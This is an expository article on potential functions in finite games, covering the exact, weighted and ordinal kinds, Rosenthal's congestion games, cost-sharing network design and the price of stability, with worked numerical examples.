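# Exact and approximate potential functions in games

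## What a potential function is and why it makes selfish moves stop

A potential function assigns one number to each outcome of a game, and that number falls whenever a single player changes strategy to lower their own cost. The same function applies to every player, even though each has their own cost, and it need not measure anything the players care about. If a finite game has a potential function, players who keep changing strategy one at a time to lower their own costs can never return to an earlier outcome, because the number falls with each change. They therefore stop at an outcome where no player can lower their own cost by changing strategy alone.

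Robert Rosenthal used a potential function in 1973 for games in which players share facilities, such as roads, whose cost to each player depends on the number of users. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory in *Potential Games* (1996), which has since been applied well outside economics. Sandholm's *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (2009) lists applications from genetic competition to network congestion, and Hao and Shi's *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) mentions wireless networks and offshore wind energy. Many games have no exact potential. For these, researchers either alter the candidate function until it works or use one that follows the players' costs only approximately.

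### Games, moves and equilibria

A game has a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that determines each player's cost from the strategies all the players choose. An outcome consists of one strategy for each player. A finite game has finitely many players and strategies, and therefore finitely many outcomes. A player makes a unilateral deviation by changing strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. The deviation is an improving move if it lowers that player's own cost, regardless of its effect on the others.

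A pure equilibrium is an outcome in which no player randomises and no player has an improving move. John Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game only if players may randomise. Luckraz (2026) points out in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* that the theorem does not establish when a pure equilibrium exists.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the table below, the first number in each cell is player 1's cost, the second is player 2's, and the number in brackets is a potential.

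| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 (potential 2) | 3, 0 (potential 1) |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, 3 (potential 1) | 2, 2 (potential 0) |

Apt's lecture slides *Potential Games* present the same game with payoffs, which players try to raise. Subtracting each payoff from 3 turns it into a cost, and a potential that rises in the payoff version falls in the cost version.

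The potential here counts the players who still cooperate, so it is 2 when both do. If player 1 defects, their cost drops from 1 to 0 and the potential drops to 1. If player 2 then defects as well, player 2's cost drops from 3 to 2 and the potential drops to 0. Neither player can then gain by switching, so mutual defection is a pure equilibrium, and the only one.

As players defect, the potential falls but the total cost rises, from 2 when both cooperate to 3 when one defects and 4 when both do. The potential is therefore lowest where the players are worst off as a group. This happens because a potential reflects only the moving player's own gain, and a player who defects here saves 1 while adding 2 to the other's cost.

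### Four kinds of potential

Monderer and Shapley distinguished several kinds of potential by how closely the function must follow the players' costs. Let cᵢ be player i's cost, Φ the potential, s an outcome, and s′ the outcome after player i alone switches strategy. The conditions below must hold for every player and every unilateral deviation.

| Kind of potential | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = cᵢ(s′) − cᵢ(s) |
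| Weighted | cᵢ(s′) − cᵢ(s) = wᵢ · [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)], with one fixed wᵢ > 0 per player |
| Ordinal | Φ(s′) < Φ(s) if and only if cᵢ(s′) < cᵢ(s) |
| Generalized ordinal | Φ(s′) < Φ(s) whenever cᵢ(s′) < cᵢ(s) |

Each condition implies the one below it. All four guarantee that improving moves end at a pure equilibrium, and the stronger ones guarantee more.

When a player switches strategy, an exact potential changes by the same amount as that player's cost, as well as in the same direction. Sandholm gives an equivalent description: each player's cost is the potential, which is the same for everyone, plus a term that depends only on the other players' choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 1's cost is the potential minus 1 if player 2 cooperates, and the potential plus 2 if player 2 defects. Player 1 can't change the extra term, so the strategy that minimises the potential also minimises player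 1's cost. Because the amounts match, if an outcome's potential is within 0.1 of the lowest possible value, no player can save more than 0.1 by moving.

A weighted potential works like an exact potential once each player's costs are rescaled. Suppose two friends each choose between a good café and a bad one. The first friend's cost is 0 if they meet at the good café, 1 if they meet at the bad one and 2 if they miss each other. The second friend's costs are ten times as large. The first friend's cost is then a weighted potential, with weights 1 and 10. Dividing the second friend's costs by 10 would make it an exact potential without changing either friend's behaviour.

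An ordinal potential has to match only the direction of each change in a player's cost, not its size. Apt's example is the prisoner's dilemma with one change: when both defect, player 2's cost is 1 instead of 2. Defecting still lowers each player's cost whatever the other does, so the numbers 2, 1, 1, 0 still form an ordinal potential. No weighted potential exists. Defecting lowers player 1's cost by exactly 1 in either case, so a weighted potential would have to drop by equal amounts on player 1's two possible moves. In a two-by-two table, it would then also have to drop by equal amounts on player 2's two moves, but defecting lowers player 2's cost by 1 against a cooperator and by 2 against a defector.

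This fragility is typical. Milchtaich (2015), in *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games*, calls the exact potential a cardinal concept, because changing the payoffs while keeping their order usually destroys it. An ordinal potential survives such changes and still identifies every pure equilibrium. Yildiz (2024), in the slides *Potential Games*, states that the pure equilibria of a game with an ordinal potential are the same as those of the game in which every player's cost is the potential.

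A generalized ordinal potential identifies the equilibria less completely. It must fall when a player gains by moving, but it can rise, fall or stay the same when a player moves without gaining. If every player always pays 1, any function meets this condition, and every outcome is an equilibrium, including those where the function is high.

### Why improving moves must end

The argument needs only the weakest condition, that Φ falls with every improving move.

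A finite game with such a function has finitely many outcomes, so at least one of them has the lowest value of Φ. An improving move from that outcome would lower Φ further, which is impossible. So no player has an improving move, and the outcome is a pure equilibrium.

If the players start at any outcome and make improving moves one at a time, in any order, Φ falls at each step, so they never return to an outcome they have left. The sequence therefore ends after fewer moves than the game has outcomes. It can end only at a pure equilibrium, where nobody has an improving move left. This bound is loose (twenty players with two strategies each have more than a million outcomes), and how many moves players actually need is a separate and much harder question.

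The existence argument starts from an outcome with the lowest value of Φ, but only comparisons with outcomes one deviation away matter in it. Any local minimum, meaning an outcome whose potential no single player can lower by switching, is therefore an equilibrium. For the two friends, meeting at the good café has potential 0, the lowest possible value, and meeting at the bad café has potential 1. If either friend alone leaves the bad café, they miss each other and the potential rises to 2. Both meetings are equilibria, and friends who start at the bad café stay there.

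The guarantee that selfish moves stop depends on players moving one at a time. If the friends have missed each other and both switch cafés at the same moment, they miss each other again, and this can go on forever. Each expected to gain, but both deviated at once, and every kind of potential restricts only changes made by a single player.

### Testing for an exact potential

An exact potential is unique up to an added constant. Suppose Φ and Ψ are both exact potentials for the same game. When a player deviates, both change by that player's change in cost, so Φ − Ψ stays the same. Players can get from any outcome to any other by switching one after another, so Φ − Ψ has the same value everywhere. The other kinds of potential are not unique in this way. For example, doubling or squaring the numbers 2, 1, 1, 0 gives another ordinal potential for the prisoner's dilemma.

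Uniqueness also suggests how to find the function. We can give a starting outcome potential 0, reach any other outcome through unilateral deviations, and add up the movers' cost changes along the way. If an exact potential exists, this must produce it. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) uses the "battle of the sexes", in which a couple would rather be together than apart but disagree about opera and football. Converted to costs, with player 1's cost first, the outcomes are 0 and 1 if both choose opera, 1 and 0 if both choose football, and 3 each if they choose differently.

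We assign potential 0 to opera together. If player 1 switches to football, player 1's cost rises by 3, so that outcome has potential 3. If player 2 follows, player 2's cost falls by 3, so football together has potential 0. If player 2 switches first instead, player 2's cost rises by 2, so that outcome has potential 2. Player 1 then follows and saves 2, which again gives football together potential 0. Each player's cost is 3 in both outcomes where the couple split up, but the potentials differ because either player would save 3 by joining the other in the first outcome and 2 in the second.

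An exact potential requires only that such routes agree, which can be checked with Monderer and Shapley's four-cycle test. The test holds everyone's strategy fixed except for two players. The first player switches strategy, then the second switches, then the first switches back, and then the second switches back. Each move changes the cost of the player who made it, and the test adds up these four changes. An exact potential exists if and only if this sum is zero for every pair of players, every pair of strategies for each of them, and every choice by the others. Two players with ten strategies each require 45 × 45 = 2,025 sums.

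If Φ exists, the four changes are changes in Φ along a closed loop, so they cancel. For the other direction, Luckraz uses an equivalent condition, that when two players each make a move, their two cost changes add up to the same total whichever of them goes first. Swapping two neighbouring moves by different players therefore leaves the total unchanged on any walk from the starting outcome to a target. Repeated swaps put all of player 1's moves first, then all of player 2's, and so on. The other players stand still during player 1's moves, so the changes add up to the same amount as a direct move to player 1's last strategy. The same holds for each later player. Every walk to the target therefore has the same total as the walk on which each player in turn goes straight to their final strategy.

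That total is the potential of the target. If a player then deviates from the target, adding this move to the walk changes the total by exactly the deviator's change in cost, as the definition requires. Luckraz notes that when strategies are numbers and costs vary smoothly with them, the corresponding condition is an equality of mixed second derivatives.

In the prisoner's dilemma the four changes are −1, −1, +1 and +1, which sum to zero. Matching pennies fails the test. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, player 2 wins if they differ, and the loser pays the winner 1, so the loser's cost is 1 and the winner's is −1. Suppose both start with heads. Player 2 is losing, switches to tails and saves 2. Now player 1 is losing, switches to tails and saves 2. Player 2 then goes back to heads, followed by player 1, each saving 2, and both are where they began. The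 four changes sum to −8, so no exact potential exists.

A nonzero sum rules out an exact potential but not other kinds. In the altered prisoner's dilemma, the changes are −1, −2, +1 and +1, which sum to −1, yet the game still has an ordinal potential. Matching pennies has no potential of any kind, because all four moves in its cycle are improving, and a function can't fall at every step and return to its starting value. It has no pure equilibrium either. Candogan and colleagues split any finite game into a part that has a potential, a part made of such cycles, and a remainder that does not affect anyone's incentives. In matching pennies the potential part is zero.

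A game can have a pure equilibrium without having a potential. Apt adds a third strategy to matching pennies that gives both players −1 whenever either of them uses it. If both use it, neither can gain by switching, so this is a pure equilibrium. But players who start with heads or tails never reach it through selfish moves. The loser would still get −1 by switching to the third strategy and gains only by switching to the other side of the coin, so play cycles as in ordinary matching pennies. A potential is thus sufficient for a pure equilibrium, and it also guarantees that selfish moves lead to one.

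### Games where moves end but no ordinal potential exists

Improving moves can be guaranteed to end even when the ordinal condition fails. Monderer and Shapley showed this with a game of two players and two strategies each. The game's costs are shown below, with a generalized ordinal potential in brackets.

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays top** | 1, 2 (potential 3) | 0, 2 (potential 0) |
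| **Player 1 plays bottom** | 0, 2 (potential 2) | 2, 1 (potential 1) |

From top left, player 1 moves to bottom and saves 1. Player 2 then moves to right and saves 1, and player 1 moves back to top and saves 2. At top right neither player can gain by moving, so the moves end there. Player 2 could complete the cycle by moving back to top left, but would save nothing because player 2 pays 2 in both cells.

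That indifference rules out an ordinal potential. An ordinal potential would have to fall three times on the way from top left to top right. It would also need the same value in those two cells, because player 2's cost is the same in both and an ordinal potential can change only when the mover's cost does. A generalized ordinal potential can differ between the two cells, so the values 3, 2, 1, 0 along the path work.

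*A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games* (Voorneveld and Norde, 1996) shows that a finite game has an ordinal potential if and only if it has no weak improvement cycle, a closed sequence of unilateral deviations in which no mover's cost rises and at least one mover's cost falls. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (Lakheshar and Rezagholi, 2026) restates this rule in terms of groups. Two outcomes are in the same group if players can get from each to the other by moves that never raise the mover's cost. An ordinal potential exists if and only if no move inside a group lowers the mover's cost. In the game above, all four outcomes are in one group and three of the moves inside it lower the mover's cost, so the game has no ordinal potential.

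Monderer and Shapley proved that a finite game has a generalized ordinal potential if and only if every sequence of improving moves ends, a condition they called the finite improvement property. The argument above shows that a potential forces the moves to end. *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Milchtaich, 2026) gives a short proof of the converse. Suppose every sequence ends. Then no outcome can recur, so the longest sequence of improving moves from each outcome has finite length. Assign that length to the outcome; it is zero exactly at the equilibria. If an improving move leads from s to t, putting that move in front of the longest sequence from t gives a sequence from s, so the assigned length falls by at least 1 with every improving move. For the game above, this gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, the potential in the table.

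Computing a generalized ordinal potential using the theorem requires already knowing that the moves end, so finding one this way reveals less than finding an exact potential. In practice, the useful potentials are those that somebody can write down directly from the costs. The theorem also implies that a game with even one improvement cycle has none of the four kinds of potential, so the search can stop once a cycle is found. Some games with cycles still have a weaker property, in which at least one sequence of improving moves from each outcome reaches an equilibrium. Milchtaich shows that this property holds in every finite game where players act in turn and see all earlier actions.

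Approximate potentials measure error either as a ratio or as a difference. *On approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games with polynomial latencies* (Caragiannis and Fanelli, 2019) defines a ρ-approximate potential as a function that is guaranteed to fall only when a player's move cuts their own cost by more than a factor ρ. Moves of that size must therefore end, and they end at a ρ-approximate equilibrium, where no player can cut their cost by more than that factor. When one player deviates, an α-potential changes by an amount within α of the change in that player's cost. Hao and Shi show that no player can save more than α by leaving an outcome that minimises the α-potential.

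## Facilities whose price depends on the number of users

Rosenthal's games with shared facilities are now called congestion games. Each has finitely many players and finitely many facilities, such as machines or links in a communication network. Each strategy is a set of facilities, and different players may have different sets to choose from. Each facility has a price that depends only on how many players use it, and every user pays that price. A player's cost is the sum of the prices of the facilities in their chosen set.

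In symbols, let p_f(k) be the price of facility f when it has k users, and let n_f(s) be its number of users in outcome s. Player i, who chooses the set sᵢ, then pays

cᵢ(s) = Σ p_f(n_f(s)), summed over the facilities f in sᵢ.

### Why total cost is not a potential

If a player's move changed nobody else's cost, the total cost, meaning the sum of what all the players pay, would be an exact potential, because it would change by exactly as much as that player's own cost.

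But other players' costs do change. Suppose three players each choose facility A or facility B. At A, each user pays a price equal to the number of users there. At B, the price is always 3.5. Two players are at A and one is at B, so the costs are 2, 2 and 3.5, and the total is 7.5. If the player at B moves to A, A has three users and each pays 3. The mover saves 0.5, so this is an improving move, yet the total rises to 9.

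Total cost rises by 1.5 because the mover saves 0.5 while each of the two players already at A pays 1 more. It therefore fails even the weakest condition for a potential, which requires the function to fall with every improving move. Rescaling doesn't help, because any increasing function of total cost also rises with this move. A potential for this game has to reflect the mover's saving but not the extra cost to the other two.

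### Rosenthal's potential

Rosenthal's function adds up, for each facility, the price for one user, the price for two users, and so on up to the present number of users:

Φ(s) = Σ_f [p_f(1) + p_f(2) + … + p_f(n_f(s))].

With two players at A and one at B, the potential is (1 + 2) + 3.5 = 6.5. After the player at B moves to A, it is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The drop of 0.5 is exactly what the mover saves. The table gives both functions for every way of dividing the three players.

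| Players at A | Each pays at A | Total cost | Rosenthal's potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

If all three players start at B, they move to A one after another, saving 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the potential falls by the same amounts. Total cost falls with the first two moves and rises with the third, so the players end up all using A, although total cost is lowest when two use A and one uses B.

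Total cost sometimes falls along with the potential. Apt uses an example with three roads between two Polish cities, Gliwice and Katowice. The left road costs each driver 1, 2 or 3 when it has one, two or three drivers, the middle road 1, 4 or 5, and the right road 1, 5 or 6. With one driver on the left road and two on each of the others, the potential is 1 + (1 + 4) + (1 + 5) = 12. If a driver moves from the right road to the left one, that driver pays 2 instead of 5, and the potential drops by the same amount, to 9. Total cost drops by 6, from 19 to 13, which is twice the mover's saving, because the driver who remains on the right road saves 4 and the driver already on the left road pays 1 more.

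### Why the mover counts as the last user

Kesselheim (2020) proves the general result in *Introduction to Congestion Games* by imagining that the players arrive one at a time. Each player chooses their facilities and pays the current prices, and nobody pays more when others arrive later. The first user of a facility pays its price for one user, the second pays its price for two, and so on. These payments add up to Rosenthal's potential. The order of arrival doesn't affect the sum, because the k-th user of a facility pays its price for k users, whoever that user is.

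Now suppose that player i deviates from s to s′. Since any order gives the same sum, let player i arrive last. Everyone else has already arrived, so player i pays the prices for the full number of users, which is exactly player i's cost in s. If player i chooses the new strategy instead, the earlier arrivals and their payments are the same as before, and player i's payment is exactly their cost in s′. The two sums differ only in that last payment, so

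Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = cᵢ(s′) − cᵢ(s).

For a different deviator, the same argument puts that player last. Φ is therefore an exact potential.

This is why the potential leaves out the price increases that the mover causes for others. In the example, A contributes 1 + 2 to the potential before the third player joins, and the third player adds 3 without changing those terms. Total cost also includes the increase from 2 to 3 for each of the two earlier users.

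Kesselheim also checks the result facility by facility. The number of users changes only at facilities that player i joins or leaves, so the rest of the potential stays the same. When player i joins a facility, the potential gains one term, the price at the new number of users, which is what player i now pays there. When player i leaves a facility, the potential loses one term, the price at the old number of users, which is what player i used to pay there. The total change in the potential therefore equals the change in player i's cost.

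The argument works facility by facility, so a strategy can contain any number of facilities. In one of Kesselheim's examples, player 1 can take a direct link with a constant price of 4 or a route of three links. Two of the three links are free, and the third has a price equal to its number of users. Players 2 and 3 must use that third link. The potential is 4 + (1 + 2) = 7 if player 1 takes the direct link and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 if player 1 takes the longer route. Switching from the direct link to the longer route also lowers player 1's cost from 4 to 3, so the cost and the potential both fall by 1.

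Every congestion game therefore has a pure equilibrium, and players who make improving moves one at a time always reach such an equilibrium. This holds for any number of players, any prices and any sets of facilities that players may choose from.

### Why an equilibrium need not be the best outcome

UCSB's *Congestion and Potential Games*, a set of lecture notes, puts the formulas for total cost and the potential side by side. For one facility with n users they are:

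- total cost: n · p(n)
- potential: p(1) + p(2) + … + p(n)

The total cost of a facility is the current price times the number of users, n. The potential is the sum of the prices for 1, 2, ..., n users. The two are equal when the price is constant, as at B. When the price rises with use, the potential is lower than total cost, and the gap grows with the number of users. At A, the gap is 1 with two users and 3 with three. The potential therefore understates what crowded facilities cost the players as a group.

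In the example with A and B, the only equilibrium has all three players at A and costs 9 in total, while the cheapest outcome costs 7.5. A single player's choice can raise the total cost in this way. In Kesselheim's network, player 1 prefers the longer route, where each of the three players pays 3, for a total of 9. On the direct link, player 1 would pay 4 and the others 2 each, for a total of 8.

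The UCSB notes end by asking whether an operator could bring the two functions closer together, and Rosenthal's formula suggests a way to do it. Suppose the operator adds a toll, so that a facility with k users charges each of them

k · p(k) − (k − 1) · p(k − 1),

which is the amount by which the k-th user raises total cost. When these new prices are added up from 1 to n, all the terms cancel except n · p(n). Rosenthal's potential for the game with tolls is thus the total cost of the game without them, and the outcome with the lowest total cost becomes an equilibrium.

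At A the new prices are 1, 3 and 5 for one, two and three users. With two players at A and one at B, no player gains by moving. The player at B pays 3.5 and would pay 5 at A, while each player at A pays 3 and would pay 3.5 at B. Selfish moves now stop at the cheapest outcome, provided that the tolls do not count as a loss (the operator could return the money in equal shares, for example).

### Prices that fall with use

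The proof does not require prices to rise with the number of users. Milchtaich (2013), in *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games*, notes that a price may fall as more players join and may even be negative, in which case players gain by using the facility. The deviator still counts as the last user and pays the price for the full number of users.

When prices fall with use, the potential is higher than total cost, so the better of two equilibria can have the higher potential. Suppose two players choose between A, which costs 4 for a single user and 1 each if both use it, and B, which always costs 2. If both are at B, the potential is 2 + 2 = 4. If they split up, it is 4 + 2 = 6. If both are at A, it is 4 + 1 = 5, which includes the first user's price of 4 even though neither player pays it. Both at A and both at B are equilibria, since the potential rises to 6 if either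 player moves alone. The potential is lowest with both at B, where the players pay 4 in total, but with both at A they would pay only 2.

### Every finite exact potential game is a congestion game

Rosenthal showed that every congestion game has an exact potential. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse in 1996. They showed that the strategies of any finite game with an exact potential can be represented as sets of facilities, giving a congestion game with the same players and the same cost for each player in every outcome. *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered* (Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues, 1999) gives an easier proof.

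The simplest construction starts with Sandholm's split of each player's cost into the potential and an adjustment that depends only on the other players' choices. *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* treats the two parts as separate games. In the coordination game every player pays the potential, and in the dummy game each player pays only their adjustment. The construction then finds facilities whose prices reproduce the costs in each game.

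The coordination part has one facility for each outcome. A player who chooses a strategy uses the facilities of all the outcomes in which they play that strategy. In any outcome, the only facility that every player uses is the outcome's own. Each facility's price is the potential of its outcome when every player uses it, and zero when fewer do. Every player therefore pays exactly the potential of the outcome played.

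For the dummy part, the construction has one facility for each player, called its owner, and each combination of choices by the others. The owner always uses the facility, and each other player uses it unless they make the choice listed for them. The owner is therefore the only user exactly when all the others play the listed combination. The price for one user is the owner's adjustment for that combination, and the facility is free for two or more users.

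The construction gives eight facilities for the prisoner's dilemma, where the adjustment is −1 if the partner cooperates and 2 if the partner defects.

| Facility | Player 1 uses it when | Player 2 uses it when | Price for one user | Price for two users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | cooperating | cooperating | 0 | 2 |
| Only player 2 defects | cooperating | defecting | 0 | 1 |
| Only player 1 defects | defecting | cooperating | 0 | 1 |
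| Both defect | defecting | defecting | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1's, for a cooperating partner | always | defecting | −1 | 0 |
| Player 1's, for a defecting partner | always | cooperating | 2 | 0 |
| Player 2's, for a cooperating partner | defecting | always | −1 | 0 |
| Player 2's, for a defecting partner | cooperating | always | 2 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. They share the facility "only player 2 defects" and each pay 1 there. Player 1 is alone at the facility for a defecting partner and pays 2 more, for a total of 3. Player 2 is alone at the facility for a cooperating partner and gets 1 back, for a total of 0. These totals equal the costs in the original game.

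Some of these prices are negative and some fall with use, which seems unlike ordinary congestion. Milchtaich shows how to remove both features. Adding 2 to the potential, which leaves it exact, raises the prices for two users at the four outcome facilities to 4, 3, 3 and 2, and lowers the adjustments to −3 and 0. No price now falls when a second user arrives. Adding 3 to every price then makes them all nonnegative. Because every strategy contains exactly five facilities, this raises each player's cost by 15 in every outcome and leaves incentives unchanged. Up to such a constant, every finite exact potential game is a congestion game whose prices are nonnegative and never fall with use.

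Milchtaich also proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which the facilities are the links of a network and every player travels from the same origin to the same destination. Free links, each open to only one player, join the facilities in each strategy into a route.

The theorem is of little practical help in finding a potential, because the construction uses the potential to set the prices. The construction also needs many facilities. For ten players with two strategies each, it needs 1,024 for the outcomes and 5,120 for the adjustments. The theorem is valuable because it shows how general Rosenthal's class is. Every finite game with an exact potential is a congestion game, even if it looks nothing like traffic.

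### Only the number of users may matter

Rosenthal's result requires that a facility's price depend only on how many players use it, not on who they are. Milchtaich shows that if players may differ in size, or may pay different prices at the same facility, every finite game can be written as a network congestion game, including matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium.

The rule that the price depends only on the number of users matters even when all users of a facility pay the same price. Suppose two players can each use a workshop or stay away, and staying away costs nothing. The price is 1 if player 1 uses the workshop alone, 2 if player 2 uses it alone, and q for each player if both use it. In the arrival argument, the payments add up to 1 + q if player 1 arrives first and to 2 + q if player 2 does, so the total depends on the order of arrival and cannot serve as the potential.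 The four-cycle test confirms that no exact potential exists. Starting with both away, player 1 joins (+1), player 2 joins (+q), player 1 leaves (−q) and player 2 leaves (−2), and these changes in cost sum to −1 instead of 0.

The game can still have an equilibrium even though it has no exact potential function. If q is positive, each player does best to stay away whatever the other does, so improving moves end with both players staying away.

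The shared price q cancels in the test, so it can take any value. In *A universal construction generating potential games*, Kukushkin (2016) turns this into a precise condition for games in which players choose both which facilities to use and how to use them. A facility's price may depend only on the number of users present, unless all its potential users are present, in which case it may depend on anything they do there. If every facility meets this condition, the game has an exact potential.

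The exception for facilities that every player uses covers cases that Rosenthal's games leave out. For example, three flatmates who always share a kitchen may face a common cost that depends on who cooks, who cleans and how well. When one of them acts differently, that cost changes equally for all three, so it can serve as the kitchen's part of the potential.

Kukushkin also shows that for any facility that violates the condition, there is some congestion game that loses its exact potential when that facility is added. A game with such a facility may still have a potential, because of the prices elsewhere or the players' limited choices, but checking the facilities one at a time can't guarantee one.

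The players must also add up the prices they pay. Kukushkin cites his earlier result that, if players combine prices through some other continuous and strictly increasing function, the structure of the game alone no longer guarantees an exact potential. If a player multiplies two prices together, for instance, a rise of 1 at one facility increases the product by the price at the other. The potential adds each facility's part separately, so it cannot reproduce that interaction.

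## Users who split a fixed building cost equally

Prices fall with use when players share the cost of building something. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues studied such cost sharing in networks in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (2004). Each link has a fixed building cost, and each player needs a path between two points of the network. The players build every link that somebody uses, and the users of a link split its cost equally. If a link costs 12, a single user pays 12, two users pay 6 each and three pay 4 each.

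The payments for a link add up to its building cost, so the total cost of an outcome is the cost of the links in use. The equal split follows from the Shapley value, a general rule for dividing a joint cost according to what each participant adds to it.

### The harmonic potential

The price of a link depends only on the number of its users, so this is a congestion game and Rosenthal's potential applies. For a link that costs c and has k users, the prices for one user, two users and so on add up to

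c + c/2 + c/3 + … + c/k = c · H(k), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k.

The potential of an outcome is the sum, over all links, of the link's cost times H(k), where k is the number of users on the link and H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k is the harmonic sum. When one user switches to different links, the potential changes by exactly as much as that user's own cost, as in every congestion game.

The harmonic sum grows slowly, roughly like the natural logarithm of the number of users. It is 1.5 for two users, 11/6 (about 1.83) for three, 2.93 for ten and 7.49 for a thousand. This slow growth limits how far the potential can be from the total cost.

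Total cost is again not a potential. When a player leaves a shared link for a private one, the old link still costs the same, so the total rises by the full cost of the private link even if the player saves money.

### Three players who abandon a shared path

Anshelevich and colleagues give an example that works for any number of players. With three players, all of them can use a shared path that costs 1 + ε, for a small positive ε. Each player also has a private path, costing 1 for player 1, 1/2 for player 2 and 1/3 for player 3. The total cost is lowest when everyone uses the shared path.

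In that outcome each player pays (1 + ε)/3. Players 1 and 2 would pay more on their private paths, but player 3 would pay 1/3, so player 3 leaves and saves ε/3. The two remaining players now pay (1 + ε)/2 each, so player 2 switches to the private path at 1/2, saving ε/2. Player 1 then pays the full 1 + ε, so player 1 also leaves and saves ε.

| Users of the shared path | Each pays there | Total cost | Potential |
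|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1 + ε)/3 | 1 + ε | 11/6 + 11ε/6 |
| 2 | (1 + ε)/2 | 4/3 + ε | 11/6 + 3ε/2 |
| 1 | 1 + ε | 11/6 + ε | 11/6 + ε |
| 0 | – | 11/6 | 11/6 |

With each move, the potential falls by exactly the amount the mover saves, which is ε/3, then ε/2, then ε. Total cost rises by 1/3 and then by 1/2, and falls only with the last move, after which nobody needs the shared path. The players end up paying 11/6 in total instead of 1 + ε.

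If ε is 0.06, player 3 saves 0.02 by leaving, while the other two each pay about 0.18 more. All three could go back to the shared path together, but player 3 would leave again to save the same 0.02.

No other equilibrium exists. If k players use the shared path, each pays (1 + ε)/k, and at least one of them has a private path that costs 1/k or less, so that player would pay less by switching to it. The extra cost ε is necessary because if the shared path cost exactly 1, player 3 would pay 1/3 either way, and sharing would be an equilibrium.

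### The price of stability

The price of stability is the total cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In the example it is (11/6)/(1 + ε), which approaches 11/6 as ε shrinks. With n players and private paths that cost 1, 1/2, …, 1/n, it approaches H(n).

Anshelevich and colleagues chose the best equilibrium because a network designer can often propose a solution, which users then accept or defect from. The best equilibrium is the cheapest proposal from which nobody defects. The better-known price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium, and in these games it can be as high as n. Suppose n players can all use either of two parallel links, one costing 1 and the other costing n. If all use the expensive link, each pays 1 and would also pay 1 alone on the cheap link, so nobody gains by moving. The price of anarchy cannot exceed n, because a player in equilibrium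 pays at most the full cost of their path in the cheapest outcome, which is at most n times the share they would pay in that outcome.

A potential can also bound the price of stability, which goes beyond the purpose for which Rosenthal, Monderer and Shapley used it. They showed that equilibria exist but did not compare their cost with the optimum. The bound relies on the fact that every link in use has between 1 and n users, so its harmonic sum is at least 1 and at most H(n). In every outcome, therefore,

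total cost ≤ potential ≤ H(n) · total cost.

Now let the players start at the cheapest outcome and make improving moves until they stop at an equilibrium. The potential has not risen on the way, so

cost of the equilibrium ≤ its potential ≤ potential of the cheapest outcome ≤ H(n) · lowest possible cost.

The price of stability is therefore at most H(n). With a thousand players, some equilibrium costs at most 7.49 times the optimum, but the worst equilibrium can cost a thousand times the optimum.

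In the three-player example all three inequalities are close to equalities, so no other example with three players can be much worse. At the equilibrium each link has a single user, so the total cost equals the potential. The moves from the cheapest outcome to the equilibrium lower the potential by only 11ε/6. At the cheapest outcome all the players share one path, so the potential is H(3) times the total cost.

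The argument works from any starting network, not only an optimal one, so if a designer proposes a network with total cost C, improving moves lead to an equilibrium that costs at most H(n) · C. This is useful because the best equilibrium is hard to find. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that deciding whether some equilibrium costs at most a given amount is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

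The same reasoning works for other congestion games. If the total cost is never more than A times the potential, and the potential is never more than B times the total cost, then the price of stability is at most A · B. For prices that rise linearly with the number of users, A is 2 and B is 1, so the best equilibrium costs at most twice the optimum. In the earlier two-facility example, the only equilibrium costs 9 and the optimum costs 7.5, a ratio of 1.2.

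### Building costs that grow with use

A link for many users often costs more to build than a link for one, but less per user. Anshelevich and colleagues extended the bound to links whose building cost can rise with the number of users, provided that each additional user adds no more to the cost than the one before. The users still split the cost equally.

Suppose a link costs 3 for one user, 4 for two and 5 for three. The price per user is then 3, 2 or 5/3, and with three users the link adds 3 + 2 + 5/3, or about 6.7, to the potential. This is more than the building cost of 5, because the price per user falls as users join, so each of the three terms is at least 5/3. It is less than 5 · H(3), or about 9.2, because the building cost is at most 5 with fewer users. The potential therefore lies between the building cost and H(3) times that cost, and the price of stability is again at most H(n).

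This bound is loose when building costs grow substantially with use. Kaiser (2022), in *Disjoint Paths, Dynamic Equilibria, and the Design of Networks*, reports joint work with Giannakopoulos and Waldmann that tightens it for games in which all links have the same cost function up to a scaling factor. The price of stability is then at most 1 + ln(p(1)/p(n)), where p(k) is the price each user pays when k players share the link. For a fixed building cost, p(1)/p(n) is n, so the bound is about H(n). If a link costs 3 in total for one user, 4 for two, 5 for three and so on, the ratio stays below 3, and the price of stability stays below 2.1 for any number of players.

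If the building cost grows as k^α, where k is the number of users and α is between 0 and 1, some equilibrium costs at most 1/α times the optimum. For a cost that grows as the square root of k, that is at most twice the optimum.

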